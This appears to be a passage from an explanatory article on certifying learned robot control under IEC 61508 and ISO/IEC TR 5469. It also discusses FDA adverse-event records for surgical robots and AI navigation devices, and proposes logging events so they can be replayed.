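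The entry is also narrower than the claim, since it covers AI that corrects faults, not every use of a neural network. But neural networks still present a practical obstacle, because the standard calls for developers to trace each safety requirement through the design to the tests, and they cannot trace requirements through a network's weights.

Testing alone could hardly make up for this. At level 2, a safety function in continuous use must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, and an update that affected the function would restart the count.

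Later guidance allows AI under certain conditions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology by whether developers can meet existing safety standards with it, can meet them with additional methods, or have no known way to meet them. It also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that is kept separate from those decisions. For a learned policy, it is usually simplest to put the safety function in a conventional monitor or filter and apply IEC 61508 to that. This works for a bumper or a speed limit, but not when only a neural network can recognise the danger.

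### Incidents on record

Regulators have many reports of accidents with surgical robots, but few of the robots use learning. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Common malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into patients, electrical arcing, and instruments that moved unexpectedly. A robot with a learned policy would have all of these hazards as well as those introduced by the policy.

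The reports closest to learned control concern TruDi, a navigation device rather than a robot, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the manufacturer added AI to the device in 2021, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten of the later reports involved injured patients. The reports are unconfirmed and do not establish that the AI caused any injury. Wider use or more attention could explain part of the increase.

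Harm from a robot's learned movements would be hard to find in such records. Reports seldom include the software version, and a surgeon may not know whether a movement came from a neural network or a fixed program. Collisions with delivery robots may not reach the FDA at all, because these robots are generally not medical devices.

Hospitals could make future reports more useful by having each robot save the version of its network, its sensor data and its last commands whenever someone stops it or it touches a person. Engineers could then replay the event with the old and new versions of the network. If the new version makes the same mistake, the update has not fixed the problem.
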